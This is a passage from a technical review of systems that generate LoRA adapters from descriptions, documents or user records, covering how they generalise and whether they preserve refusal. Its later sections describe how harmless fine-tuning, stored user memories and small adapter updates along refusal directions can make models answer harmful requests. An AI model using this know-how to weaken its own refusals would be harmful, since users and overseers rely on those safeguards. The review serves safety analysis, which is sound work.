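Keeping the two sets separate prevents the generator from doing well by copying the examples into the adapter. Augenstein and colleagues add a form of context distillation in which the teacher's prompt contains the user's examples.

This loss rewards an adapter for making the user's own words more probable on the kind of task in the user's record. If someone writes insulting reviews, an adapter that writes insulting reviews gets a lower loss. As with Doc-to-LoRA, the loss does nothing to protect refusal unless developers add harmful requests to the training. They could also generate the safety behaviour itself from a written policy. The loss is also averaged over users, so a group that makes up one user in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of it, and the generator can serve that group badly and still have a low average loss.

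The researchers trained one version on 14,745 Amazon reviewers and tested it on 512 others, giving it eight examples from each. They scored the output by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order. With Google's Gemma 3 1B as the base model and rank-32 adapters, the average score rose from 33.4 with one shared adapter to 34.8 with generated ones, and 87 per cent of users got a better score. Across both base models and both ranks, generated adapters improved the score for 70 to 87 per cent of users on reviews and Reddit posts, but for only 51 to 55 per cent on academic paper titles.

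The share of users who benefit depends on the measure. On Reddit posts, the same configuration improved ROUGE-1 for 83 per cent of users, but it made the users' actual words more probable for only 5 per cent.

The adapters capture something specific to the user. When Augenstein and colleagues gave each reviewer a rank-4 adapter generated from another person's reviews, average ROUGE-1 fell from 34.1 to 31.9. The shared adapter scored 33.1, so using the wrong person's adapter was worse than not personalising.

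Augenstein and colleagues expect their method to fail an "iconoclastic" user, because it relies on new users being similar to, or in between, those in the training data. They argue that only training an adapter on that person's own examples would help much. Tan and colleagues' results partly contradict this. For users with unusual profile embeddings, separately trained adapters did worse than the unadapted model on classification tasks, but they predicted product ratings best, with an average error of 0.20 stars against 0.26 for generated adapters. A user with an unusual embedding may not behave unusually, though, so it is still unclear how well generators serve people who do.

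### Cultures as contexts

Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *Zhyper*, cut down what the generator has to write. Their system learns one pair of thin matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix it adapts, and every context shares them. The generator outputs only a short list z of r numbers, which goes between them:

W' = W + B diag(z) A

Here diag(z) is an r × r matrix with the numbers of z along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. At rank 8, the added term is the same as

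z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + … + z₈b₈a₈

where b₁ is the first column of B, a₁ is the first row of A, and so on. Each product is a fixed change to the weight matrix, and the context decides only how strongly to apply it and in which direction. Abdalla and colleagues adapt two matrices in each of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, so a whole context comes down to 512 numbers, compared with about 3.4 million in an ordinary adapter of the same rank. A safety team could examine all 512 fixed changes one at a time, though this would miss harm that appears only when several combine.

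On the ten benchmarks used for Text-to-LoRA, Zhyper scored 65.9 per cent with 4.2 million trained weights, and Text-to-LoRA scored 66.4 per cent with 110 million. Abdalla and colleagues argue from learning theory that a generator with so few outputs should carry over better to unseen contexts. Their calculation counts only the numbers in z, as if A and B were fixed in advance, but Zhyper learns A and B from the same data, so the guarantee is weaker than the calculation suggests.

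For cultures, they collected questions and popular answers from Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman, covering 14 countries and 5 larger regions. A language model used samples of these posts to write short descriptions of each culture, mixed with commands such as "Think like someone from Argentina." They tested the adapted models on CulturalBench, a set of 1,696 questions about everyday customs in 45 countries, such as who pays for a meal in Korea. In the easy version, the model chooses one of four answers, while in the hard version it must judge each answer true or false and get all four right.

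| Method | Seen countries, easy (%) | Seen countries, hard (%) | Unseen countries, easy (%) | Unseen countries, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58.6 | 35.0 | 53.9 | 30.5 |
| Base model with the description in its prompt | 64.1 | 34.1 | 62.9 | 31.5 |
| One adapter shared by all countries | 66.2 | 28.3 | 64.9 | 29.1 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 65.9 | 34.4 | 63.6 | 32.1 |
| Zhyper | 70.2 | 40.4 | 67.8 | 36.3 |

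Zhyper keeps most of its advantage on countries absent from its training, beating the prompted model by almost five points in both versions. The results for unseen regions are more mixed. On North America, Zhyper scored 71.8 per cent on the easy version and the shared adapter 68.4. On Oceania, Zhyper scored 69.2 and the shared adapter 76.9. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that Oceania differs more from the training regions. Judging by the percentages, though, the Oceania test probably had only about 26 questions, in which case the gap is two questions and could easily be chance.

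CulturalBench tests knowledge of customs, such as who pays for dinner, so a model can do well on it and still give dangerous advice. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter the Reddit posts for harmful content and that Reddit's users may not represent their countries. The adapters could have learned some harmful content along with the customs.

### Measured features instead of descriptions

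It is hard to say how much these cultural descriptions differ from one another in ways that matter. The 2023 dialect system had a firmer basis in linguists' records, so Xiao and colleagues could calculate how well the training dialects covered a new dialect.

They held out each of five dialects in turn, trained on the other four, and averaged the scores on seven language-understanding tests. The average rose from 73.0 to 74.7 for African American Vernacular English, from 76.2 to 77.0 for Nigerian English, and by less than half a point for Indian and Singaporean English. It fell from 78.8 to 78.6 for Chicano English, which is close to standard American English. Nearly all of the largest gain came from one test of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

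The feature lists seem to help. A single adapter trained on the same four dialects without feature lists lowered the Singaporean score from 72.1 to 71.3, while the generated adapter raised it to 72.5. On a test of recognising duplicate questions, a feature list helped roughly as much as 250 annotated examples of the dialect, though only as much as about 25 to 50 for two of the five dialects. This is useful where annotators are hard to find. The evidence is limited to a small older model, RoBERTa, and to dialect text that a program produced by applying grammatical rules. The language of real speakers also differs in vocabulary and subject, and varies from one speaker to another.

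### Harmless memories and harmful requests

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines whether personalisation affects refusal in agents that store memories about their users. Its test, PS-Bench, is built from the chat histories of ten user roles, which cover ordinary matters such as hobbies, work and plans. For each harmful request, the agent retrieves three memories and adds them to the prompt. A comparison agent receives the same request without memories, and an automatic judge decides whether each response is harmful.

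GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 14.5 per cent of the requests without memories and to between 24.5 and 29.3 per cent with them, depending on the memory system. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 9.0 per cent to between 21.4 and 30.9 per cent. Across five models and five memory systems, adding memories raised the rate by between 15.8 and 243.7 per cent of its starting value, although the memories were true and nobody had planted them to mislead the agent.

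Guo and colleagues attribute this to "intent legitimation", in which a memory makes a harmful request look innocent. In their example, an agent that remembers a user's hiking trips treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires. To test this explanation, they added conversations about a single theme, such as depression or money trouble. Harmful responses increased mainly for requests related to that theme, which is stronger evidence for their explanation than the overall increase.

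The effect also varied by user. When the researchers reworded the requests to suit each role, the largest increase was for Deborah, who has lost close family and friends and relies on the assistant for emotional support. Evan, who mostly talks about daily routines, had the lowest rate, so a safety test with users like him would have missed most of the problem.

These agents stored their memories as text, so the study shows a risk of personalisation but does not measure the effect of generated weights. An adapter generated from the same memories might affect refusal less or more than the text did.

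The effect could pass into the weights through context distillation. Suppose developers distill a user's memories into an adapter and include harmful requests in the training to preserve refusal. The teacher would have the memories in its prompt, which Guo and colleagues found makes a model refuse less often, and the adapter would learn to refuse less often too. For harmful requests, it would be safer to train the adapter on the responses the base model gives without the memories.

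A fix that works for memories stored as text may also be harder to apply to weights. Guo and colleagues had the agent identify memories that might excuse a request and add a reminder not to use them that way. For GPT-4o-mini with one memory system, this cut harmful responses from 28.7 to 19.6 per cent, below the 23.1 per cent without any memories. Once the memories are in an adapter, the agent has no separate passage to identify. It could still receive a general reminder, but some generated adapters make a model less likely to follow instructions in its prompt.

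### Who gains and who goes untested

Tailoring can also make a model safer. *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a comforting answer may calm one student but push another, who is close to dropping out, towards a dangerous decision. The team wrote 92,908 scenarios about students and rated 18 models' responses from 1 to 5. Without information about the student, no model averaged more than 2.42. With the student's profile in the prompt, scores rose above 3 in several areas of risk. Part of that rise comes from the scoring itself, because one of its three ratings measures how well the response fits the profile. This is again evidence about text, but it shows that the harmful-response rate h, when measured with a fixed list of requests and a judge that ignores who is asking, will miss answers that are harmful only to some people.

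The practical case for generating adapters is stronger. Profile-to-PEFT produces a user's adapter in 0.57 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds to train one, and the time saved makes up for training the generator after about 1,450 users. An adapter generated from a list of a dialect's features can give its speakers some benefit even if the dialect has no annotated data. If the generator runs on a phone, the user's history can stay on the phone.

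Tan and colleagues warn that an adapter is a compressed record of its user, so someone might recover sensitive facts from it. They also warn that a specially written profile could produce a model that misleads the user. If an adapter stays on the phone, the safety team can't test it unless the phone runs the tests itself. Augenstein and colleagues want to train the generator on real users' data so that the training data covers more people, but they have not yet studied how the usual method of anonymising that data would affect the generator.

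The worry is greatest for people with rare traits. Suppose 25 of the company's 50,000 customers share an unusual trait, and the safety team tests the adapters of 300 customers chosen at random. There is an 86 per cent chance that the sample includes none of the 25, in which case all of their adapters could be unsafe without affecting the results.

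## How well generated adapters work outside the training contexts

A generator can also write an adapter that simply does its job badly for an unusual customer. How well its adapters work depends heavily on what is new about the context. One generator stored books of an unfamiliar kind nearly as well as its training documents, but its adapters were almost useless for documents twice as long as any it had trained on.

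### Changed wording

Text-to-LoRA's training descriptions are short briefings. The one for mathematical word problems, quoted in *LoRA Adapters On Tap*, begins "This task challenges your problem-solving abilities through mathematical reasoning." A user's description might be much plainer, such as "do these sums". Adapters score lower when the description doesn't fit the task, which Charakorn and colleagues take as a sign that the adapters are specialised for the task described.

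A user also needs two descriptions of the same task to work equally well, but The Decoder reports that Text-to-LoRA is sensitive to wording and performs worse with vague descriptions. In its example, a problem about counting sheep, both the base model and the model with an adapter generated from a poor description gave the wrong answer. Adapters from precise descriptions led to the right answer, but the calculations differed between adapters, which a test of final answers alone would not detect.

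*In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* reports how much giving the generator a wrong instruction can hurt performance. The generator turns each instruction into a rank-4 adapter for Kimi-Audio, a model that accepts both speech and text. Normally the generator and the model receive the same instruction. In one experiment, the researchers always asked the model whether two speakers had the same gender and changed only the generator's instruction.

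| Instruction given to the generator | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The same one that the model received | 88.0 |
| Name the gender of whoever speaks for longer | 82.6 |
| Name the gender of each of two speakers | 76.7 |
| Name the gender of one speaker | 75.2 |
| Transcribe the speaker with the higher pitch | 71.8 |
| Transcribe the audio | 65.7 |
| A meaningless sentence about a purple telescope | 63.2 |

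A single adapter trained on all the tasks scored 76.3 per cent. An adapter generated from a closely related instruction scored higher, and one generated from an unrelated instruction scored much lower. The generator outputs only weights, so users get no warning that the sentence about the telescope made no sense. None of the wrong instructions was a paraphrase of the right one, so the test didn't measure the effect of harmless rewording.

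Broader training seems to help with new tasks. Charakorn and colleagues found that Text-to-LoRA scored higher on new tasks when it was trained on more tasks, and The Decoder reports that the scores also depend on how closely a new task matches the training data. These could be the same effect, since a larger set of training tasks is more likely to include one similar to the new task.

### New combinations of familiar abilities

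The audio researchers mainly wanted to know whether a model can recombine what it has learned. For example, a model that can recognise a speaker's gender and compare the pitch of two recordings should be able to say whether two speakers have the same gender. The researchers trained on about 4.5 million English speech examples and tested on 29 tasks that combine simple abilities. Some tasks require several facts about one recording. Others require the model to choose a speaker by one feature and report another, such as naming the language of whoever speaks for longer.

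The researchers also checked how new the test tasks were. They had a language model tag the training examples, then counted the examples that matched each task. Of the 29 tasks, 22 had at least one match when a match required only the same abilities and general structure, but only 11 did when it also required the same operations and form of output. A developer could therefore describe most of this test as familiar or most of it as new, depending on the definition of a match.

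The table uses the stricter count. Each number is a system's score as a percentage of the best system's score on the same task, averaged over the tasks in the group. A system that was the best on every task would get 100.

| Method | Over 1,000 matching examples (7 tasks) | 1 to 1,000 (4 tasks) | None (18 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio without an adapter | 64.8 | 28.2 | 61.4 |
| One shared adapter, rank 4 | 93.5 | 96.1 | 89.0 |
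| One shared adapter, rank 80 | 93.9 | 91.1 | 82.4 |
| Adapters generated from a single embedding, as in Text-to-LoRA | 92.4 | 71.8 | 92.2 |
| Adapters generated from every token of the instruction | 98.2 | 99.5 | 98.1 |

The generator that reads every token had its largest advantage over the rank-4 shared adapter on tasks with no matching examples. Its size doesn't explain this, because the rank-80 shared adapter has about as many trained weights but did worse than the generator on those tasks. In a separate comparison, raising the shared adapter's rank from 2 to 80 improved accuracy on familiar tasks from 62.5 to 70.1 per cent, but scores on tasks with no matching examples peaked at rank 4. A developer who chose the rank by testing familiar tasks would therefore have chosen a poor one for new tasks.

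Text-to-LoRA's design did worse here than on text. It averaged 91.0 across the study's five groups of tasks, slightly below the rank-4 shared adapter's 92.0. The researchers argue that a single embedding loses details of an instruction, such as which ability to apply to which speaker. The results only partly fit that explanation, because the design beat the shared adapters on the 18 tasks with no matches but fell far behind them on the four tasks with few matches.

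These relative scores make the best system look closer to perfect than it is. When asked for the genders of three speakers, the model was right 80.2 per cent of the time with generated adapters and 62.6 per cent with the shared adapter. A model that correctly identifies one speaker's gender with probability p should get all three right with probability p³ if its errors are independent. Accuracy was closer to p³ with the generated adapters than with the shared one, but still below it.

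Capable models without adapters can fail in the same way. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, a commercial model, identified a single speaker's gender correctly 97.6 per cent of the time. It should therefore have been able to judge whether two speakers had the same gender about 95 per cent of the time, but it was right only 57.7 per cent of the time. It answered "no" for most pairs, so it was right about 99.4 per cent of the pairs with different genders but only 16.1 per cent of those with the same gender.

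Generated adapters also improved speech translation, although the training data contained no translation. Kimi-Audio often transcribed the original language when asked for an English translation. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, was 30.3 with generated adapters and 23.9 with the shared adapter. The base model had probably already learned to translate, in which case the adapter only had to make it use that ability.

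### Rules withheld from training

Fehr and Torr (2026), in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, tested a generator that works without a base model. It writes nearly all the weights of a tiny network, about 1,200 numbers, so the results are evidence about generators in general rather than LoRA adapters. The generated network solves puzzles made of rows of coloured cells. In each puzzle, three before-and-after examples show a rule, such as flipping a bar or moving it two cells, and the network has to apply that rule to a new row. There are 14 rules, and an answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

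Fehr and Torr trained one version on the examples alone and another on the examples plus a label identifying the rule. They tested both on ten pairs of rules never combined in training, such as mirroring a row and then filling in a shape. In another experiment, they withheld each of the 14 rules in turn and trained on the other 13.

| Version | Seen rules (%) | New combinations of two rules (%) | Withheld rules (%) |
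|---|---|---|---|
| With a label | 93.0 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Without a label | 57.4 | 1.00 | 9.14 |

The label greatly improved results on seen rules but worsened them on everything new. This is probably because the generator could identify the rule from the label during training, so it had less need to work it out from the examples. A withheld rule has no label, so the generator must rely on the examples. For the company with fifty thousand customers, an industry code chosen from a menu might work like this label. If the company tested only familiar industries, it would prefer the generator that uses the code, even though that generator would do worse on a new industry.

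Neither version did well on new combinations. The 1 per cent is 20 correct answers out of 2,000, and 16 of those came from one combination, removing stray colours from a row and then mirroring it. Seven of the ten combinations produced no correct answers.

Scores on the withheld rules also varied widely around the 9.14 per cent average. Copying a pattern scored 96 per cent, three other rules scored between 4 and 20 per cent, and the remaining ten scored zero. Without pattern copying, the average would be about 2.5 per cent. When Fehr and Torr withheld that rule, the training set still included a multicoloured version of it, which probably explains the high score. But when they withheld the multicoloured version and kept the plain one, the score was zero.

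The result for moving a bar by two cells is more surprising, because the generator had trained on moves of one and three cells, and a move of two would ordinarily count as interpolation. The generator got 91 per cent of individual cells right but no complete answer right. If a new customer falls between two tested ones, that is therefore weak evidence that the generator will work well for that customer.

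These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to LoRA generators. The 561,000 training puzzles were recoloured or shifted versions of 560 originals and covered only 14 rules, while Text-to-LoRA trained on 479 tasks. A generator trained on hundreds of rules might do much better.

Generated adapters may also fail outside the training contexts because extrapolation is hard in general. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) points out that infinitely many functions fit the same training data but differ everywhere else, so extrapolation requires an assumption about how new tasks relate to old ones. In its example, a system must predict the path of a cannon shot at speed 65 from records of shots at speeds from 30 to 60. A model that maps speed directly to a path tends to fail beyond 60. The paper's method instead learns how a path changes when the speed rises by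 5, and applies that change to a recorded shot at 60. This method doesn't generate adapters, but some adapter generators contain a comparable assumption about longer documents.

### Longer documents

Doc-to-LoRA splits a long document into chunks and adds up their adapters, which assumes that a longer document needs only more of the same pieces. Charakorn and colleagues tested this assumption in the planted-number experiment mentioned earlier. They trained a simplified version of Doc-to-LoRA on texts of 32 to 256 tokens, cut into at most eight chunks. Each text contained a sentence giving a four-digit "magic number", and the question was always what the number was.

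The chunks in the test were up to 1,024 tokens long. The adapted model retrieved the number almost perfectly from up to 40 chunks, or about 40,000 tokens, which is more than 150 times the length of the longest training text. Its accuracy declined gradually on longer texts. The base model with the text in its prompt did well only up to its limit of about 8,000 tokens.

Devine and colleagues gave their generator, Internalizer, a harder task, in which the adapted model has to reproduce a whole document from the instruction "Reproduce the document." At each point, they gave the model the correct text so far and checked whether its top prediction matched the next token. The training documents were up to 4,096 tokens long, also split into at most eight chunks. The table gives results for 32 new documents, each cut to several lengths. The unadapted model, which has never seen the document, scores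 well above zero because much of any text is predictable.

| Length (tokens) | Correct with adapter (%) | Correct without adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.1 | 67.8 |
| 1,024 | 87.3 | 65.7 |
| 4,096 | 82.0 | 64.6 |
| 8,192 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| 16,384 | 25.4 | 67.6 |

At twice the training length, the adapter added almost nothing, and on a separate set of books its advantage was 0.3 points. At four times the training length, the model did far worse than it did without an adapter. A customer who uploads an overlong handbook might therefore get a model that has trouble writing ordinary text, which is much worse than forgetting the last chapters. Devine and colleagues conclude that developers must train a generator for longer documents rather than rely on extrapolation.

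The two results are compatible because finding one sentence is much easier than storing a whole document. A four-digit number has 10,000 possible values, so it carries about 13 bits of information. For the 8,192-token documents in the table, the base model's predictions leave about 2.2 bits of uncertainty per token, so an adapter would have to supply roughly 17,600 bits for perfect reproduction, about 1,300 times as much. The question in the number test is also always the same, so the generator can learn to discard everything else. If 39 of 40 chunks contain only filler, their adapters just have to avoid interfering with the adapter for the chunk that contains the number. Reproducing a document requires information from every chunk, in the right order.

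Documents can also exceed the training length by having longer chunks or more of them, and the systems differ in which they were tested on. Internalizer's chunks are never longer than 512 tokens, so at 16,384 tokens only their number was new, 32 instead of at most 8. Internalizer adds the chunks' adapters together without reducing their strength, and a sum of 32 may change the model more than anything in training did. That could explain why the longest documents did so much damage, although Devine and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Testing the same adapters at lower strength would check this explanation and take little compute.

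Charakorn and colleagues also tested Doc-to-LoRA on real documents, using chunks much longer than its training texts. The longest training text for the main version was 2,344 tokens, while the test documents ran up to 32,000. The longest documents were split into only four chunks, but at about 8,000 tokens, each chunk was more than three times as long as any training text. On one set of questions, the adapted model scored 86 per cent as high as the base model did when it read a shortened version of the document. On two other sets, it reached only 48 and 53 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent on the short passages of SQuAD.

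Long documents were also hard for adapters trained one at a time. When the researchers trained an adapter for each document on 25 practice questions, the three scores were 75, 53 and 48 per cent. So part of the weakness may come from storing a long document in a small adapter, regardless of how the adapter is made.

### New subjects and new kinds of input

Changing the subject of the text hurt performance much less than changing its length. Devine and colleagues trained Internalizer on text from PDF files and also tested it on PG-19, a collection of old books. At lengths within the training range, the adapted model predicted 81.0 per cent of the books' tokens correctly, compared with 86.2 and 87.5 per cent for two sets of PDF documents. The base model predicted the books slightly better than the PDFs, so the adapters stored less of the books, but they still raised accuracy on them by 17.3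 percentage points.

Doc-to-LoRA's training data included passages from the same question-answering collections that Charakorn and colleagues used for testing, which could have inflated its results. When they removed those passages, the relative score on SQuAD rose slightly, from 81.4 to 83.8 per cent, but the score on DROP, which involves counting and calculation, fell from 65.5 to 57.4 per cent. Unfamiliar kinds of question seem to have been a bigger problem than new documents.

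Doc-to-LoRA also tested images as context, encoding them with a model that understands both images and text. The adapter generator had been trained only on text, but it turned the encoded images into adapters for a language model that can't process images. With these adapters, the language model identified the right class out of ten for 75 per cent of the images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The images may have been less new to the generator than this suggests, because the encoding model had already converted them into the kind of activations it produces for text.

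They also reversed the usual arrangement by generating an adapter from the question and leaving the passage in the prompt. The model's answers still contained much of the right information (recall was 0.59, down from 0.74), but precision fell from 0.72 to 0.04 because the answers were long and mostly irrelevant. This adapter would not have worked for a user who wanted a short answer, even when the model had found the right fact.

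### Copying and blending

A generator that scores well on a new task may have reproduced an adapter that suits a similar training task instead of writing a new one. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025; not the MoEGen team) found extensive copying of this sort in four systems that generate the weights of small networks, such as image classifiers and networks that represent 3D shapes. All four were trained on collections of finished networks.

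The researchers compared each generated network with the closest one in the training collection. For HyperDiffusion, which generates 3D shapes, 94.4 per cent of the generated networks were within a distance of 10 of a training network, while no two training networks were within 50 of each other. The generated networks also behaved like the ones they copied. Image classifiers generated by Hyper-Representations made the same prediction as their closest training network 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for a training network and its own closest neighbour.

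For three of the systems, adding random noise to training networks produced new networks that performed about as well as the generated ones and differed about as much from the originals. The fourth, p-diff, did better than noise, but its networks closely resembled averages of the training networks. It was trained on 300 versions of one network, saved at consecutive steps of a single training run, so its training data varied little. Changing the generators' size, training them for less time or adding regularisation, which discourages overfitting, did not solve the problem.

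This finding should not transfer directly to generators trained through a task loss. The four systems were trained to imitate finished weights, so a copy counted as a success, and they didn't have to handle a description of a new task. A task loss gives the generator no stored weights to copy, which is why Zeng and colleagues distinguish hypernetworks from the systems they studied. Their result is more relevant to the version of Text-to-LoRA that learned to reproduce stored adapters, which scored lower on new tasks than the version trained through a task loss.

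A generator trained through a task loss can still be limited to blending learned components. In Fehr and Torr's system, every generated network's weights are a weighted sum of eight learned sets, and the phone-sized generator from Google similarly combines 16 learned matrices. Zhyper also combines fixed changes, and it did well on countries absent from its training, so blending isn't necessarily a weakness. But a blend can't produce a change that its learned components don't contain.

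A generator can be tested for whether it does more than retrieve by giving a new context the adapter written for the most similar context. The audio study ran a similar test with mismatched instructions, in which the best substitute adapter scored 82.6 per cent and the proper one scored 88.0. On that task, at least, the generator added something that the adapter for the most similar instruction did not. The company could run the same test on customers left out of training. If adapters written for similar customers work just as well for them, the company could replace the generator with a stored set of adapters and test every one.

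## Why refusal can fail when the task skill carries over

Even if the generator passes that test and produces chatbots that accurately answer questions about businesses left out of its training, those chatbots could be much more willing than the base model to help with a fraud or a poisoning. Developers train the generator on requests that call for an answer, and a good score on those is little evidence of how the chatbots will handle requests they should refuse.

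### What the task loss leaves open

Generators trained through a task loss or context distillation minimise an average of the form

L(φ) = 𝔼_c 𝔼_((x,y) from D(c)) [ loss(x, y; θ + H(c)) ]

where D(c) is the set of training examples for context c. If D(c) contains no harmful requests, what the adapted model does with one has no effect on L. Two generators can therefore have exactly the same loss, even though adapters from one refuse 198 of 200 harmful requests and adapters from the other refuse 120. Task scores on a new customer can't tell them apart either, because the questions in a task test also call for answers.

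A toy adapter shows how this can happen inside the weights. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, the first equal to 1 for every request and the second equal to 1 only for harmful ones. An adapter of rank 1 has a row a = (1, k) and a column b. It adds b to the layer's output for an ordinary request, with activation (1, 0), and (1 + k)b for a harmful one, with activation (1, 1). The value of k doesn't affect ordinary requests, so the loss on them is the same for every k. For harmful requests, the adapter adds nothing at k = −1, b at k = 0, and 6b at k = 5.

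The argument so far shows only that the loss does not determine k, which doesn't mean that k will take a bad value. In ordinary training, k would keep its initial value, because changing it never improves the loss. A generator instead produces a new k for each context, as a by-product of what it learned about other things. Even if k is zero, the effect depends on b. For example, an adapter that pushes every response towards Polish might just produce refusals in Polish.

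The danger is greater when b pushes towards answering. If every training request gets an answer, "always answer" and "answer unless the request is harmful" have the same loss, and the first rule is simpler. Harmful requests also share most of their features with ordinary ones, since they are questions or instructions in the same language and chat format. A change that makes an adapted model more likely to answer a question about refunds may also make it more likely to answer one about forging receipts.

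### Refusal after ordinary fine-tuning

Most evidence that this happens comes from models trained in the ordinary way. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficiency vs. Alignment* that Qi and colleagues (2023) showed that fine-tuning all of a model's weights on harmless data can weaken its refusals, and reported that some methods that train only a few weights may do more damage. In their own experiments, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning on harmless examples alone can compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions.

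Taraghi and colleagues wanted to know how far the effect depends on the method and the base model. They took four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on about 20,800 examples from one of two cleaned collections of ordinary conversations. They compared four methods:

- LoRA, here at rank 4.
- IA³, which multiplies some of the network's internal signals by learned numbers.
- Prompt-Tuning, which puts learned vectors in front of the input.
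- P-Tuning, a more elaborate version of Prompt-Tuning.

The study tested 235 models, after excluding failed runs and models that could no longer hold a conversation. Each model received 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, and another model, LLaMA-Guard 2, judged the responses. The share of safe responses fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, or eight to nine more harmful responses per 330 requests. This average drop was not statistically significant, but the results varied a good deal between base models.

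| Base model | Harmful-response rate before fine-tuning (%) | Effect of fine-tuning on safety |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 6.1 | Most stable across methods |
| Gemma-7B | 7.9 | The only significant average decline |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.1 | Largest average improvement |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | Most variable, with a standard deviation of 14.8 points |

So harmless training does not reliably damage refusal. But for a company with fifty thousand adapters, the spread across adapters matters as well as the average, because an average change near zero could include thousands of models that have become much less safe. Averaging over categories can also hide damage. Taraghi and colleagues found significant average declines for child abuse, fraud, adult content and privacy violations, and an improvement for malware. With 11 categories of equal size, a 28-point fall in one would lower the overall score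 by only about 2.5 points.

They also trained 96 models on programming exercises. These models again tended to be less safe than the base models, and in matched comparisons their safety did not differ significantly from that of models trained on conversations. The subject of the harmless data seems to have mattered little, which fits the idea that training on answers of any kind can affect refusal.

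The comparison of methods gives less support to the worry about generated adapters, because most of the generators described so far produce LoRAs. LoRA and IA³ were generally safer, while Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning more often reduced safety. But Charakorn and colleagues report that the Doc-to-LoRA architecture can also learn to produce a prefix, a set of stored activations that the model processes as if it had already read some text. A prefix is closer to the prompt-based methods, so LoRA's better results offer little reassurance about it.

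The base model matters too. Doc-to-LoRA's main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a smaller, later relative of Gemma-7B, the one model with a significant decline. Taraghi and colleagues suggest that Gemma-7B may be fragile because, according to earlier work, the neurons most involved in its safety lie in its first and last layers. Doc-to-LoRA changes every layer, so if Gemma-2-2B has the same arrangement, its refusals could be unusually easy to disturb, which is a reason to measure them.

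The training targets give some reason to expect better results from generated adapters. In the two conversation collections, other models wrote the responses, so fine-tuning pulled each base model towards an unfamiliar way of answering. Doc-to-LoRA's targets are the base model's own responses, which should disturb it less. (This doesn't apply to skill adapters that imitate another company's agent, or to personal adapters that imitate a user.)

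An ordinary adapter is trained on its own data, whereas a generated one is predicted from a context the generator may never have processed before. Errors in that prediction can damage the base model in ways that training on the context would have corrected. For example, Internalizer's adapters for overlong documents made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Harmful-response rates measured after ordinary fine-tuning therefore can't be used as an estimate, or as an upper or lower bound, for generated adapters.

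### Frozen weights and small updates

The model that answers the customer has weights θ + H(c), so H(c) can override the base model's refusal training even though θ stays frozen. All four methods in Taraghi and colleagues' comparison also left the base weights frozen. The two that more often reduced safety, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, don't alter any matrix in the network, even while the model is running.

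One benefit of freezing the base model is that removing the adapter restores the original refusals exactly. A company could therefore send requests it recognises as suspicious to the base model without the customer's adapter, though this wouldn't help with the ones it misses.

The small size of an adapter is not much protection either, because the effect of an update depends on its direction. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, build on earlier findings that refusal depends on a few directions in a model's activations. They write the activation h as

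h = Ph + (I − P)h

where P is the projection onto the refusal directions, I is the identity matrix, and the second term is everything else. If an update changes h by δ, the fraction of the update that falls along the refusal directions is

‖Pδ‖ / ‖δ‖

Suppose the activation h has length 100 and its refusal component has length 3. An update of length 3 is only 3 per cent as long as h, but if it points directly against the refusal component, it removes that component entirely. An update of the same length at right angles to the refusal directions leaves the component unchanged.

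Asif and Amiri measured these quantities while training LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples, both with LoRA and with ReFT, which edits activations directly. As training went on, harmful requests activated the refusal directions less, and the directions themselves moved. The share of the update that interfered with refusal grew, and so did the attack success rate. This shows that a small adapter can disrupt refusal. Because the training data was deliberately harmful, it doesn't show how often harmless data produces an update that interferes with refusal.

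The proposed remedy adds a penalty on ‖Pδ‖² to the training loss. On several model families, it kept attack success close to that of the original safe models while keeping task performance competitive. The penalty should suit generators, because the refusal directions come from the base model and one P could serve every context. But the penalty, like the task loss, is averaged only over ordinary training inputs. It measures how far the update moves the model along the refusal directions on requests about refunds, and the movement may be different on requests for malware.

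For a LoRA, a developer could close part of that gap by replacing B with (I − P)B. The update for an input x is then (I − P)BAx, which has no component along the refusal directions for any x or any context, because P(I − P) = 0. This works most directly where the adapted matrix writes straight into the activations that P describes. Even there, it can't guarantee refusal, because later layers may respond to the rest of the update in a way that affects refusal. Asif and Amiri cite earlier work showing that orthogonal directions can still influence each other's effects.

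### Copying a teacher that refuses

Context distillation provides a better reply, because the teacher refuses most harmful requests and a perfect copy would refuse them too. (It would also copy the base model's failures, which for Mistral-7B meant harmful responses to 148 of 330 requests.)

However, the copying extends only as far as the questions used in training. Charakorn and colleagues discuss a narrower version of this problem. An adapter distilled from a document using one question may overfit to that question, so they use a set of questions for each document and call the result "query-independent" distillation. Those questions are still all about the document. Training on a hundred questions about a pharmacy's opening hours, prices and delivery areas protects against overfitting to any one of them, but it gives the adapted model very little guidance on how to respond to a request for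 malware.

The size of the gap depends on how often harmful requests appear. Suppose the teacher begins a refusal with probability 0.98, while the adapted model begins one with probability 0.6. If the only alternative is to begin an answer, the KL divergence for that choice is

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.6) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.4) ≈ 0.42

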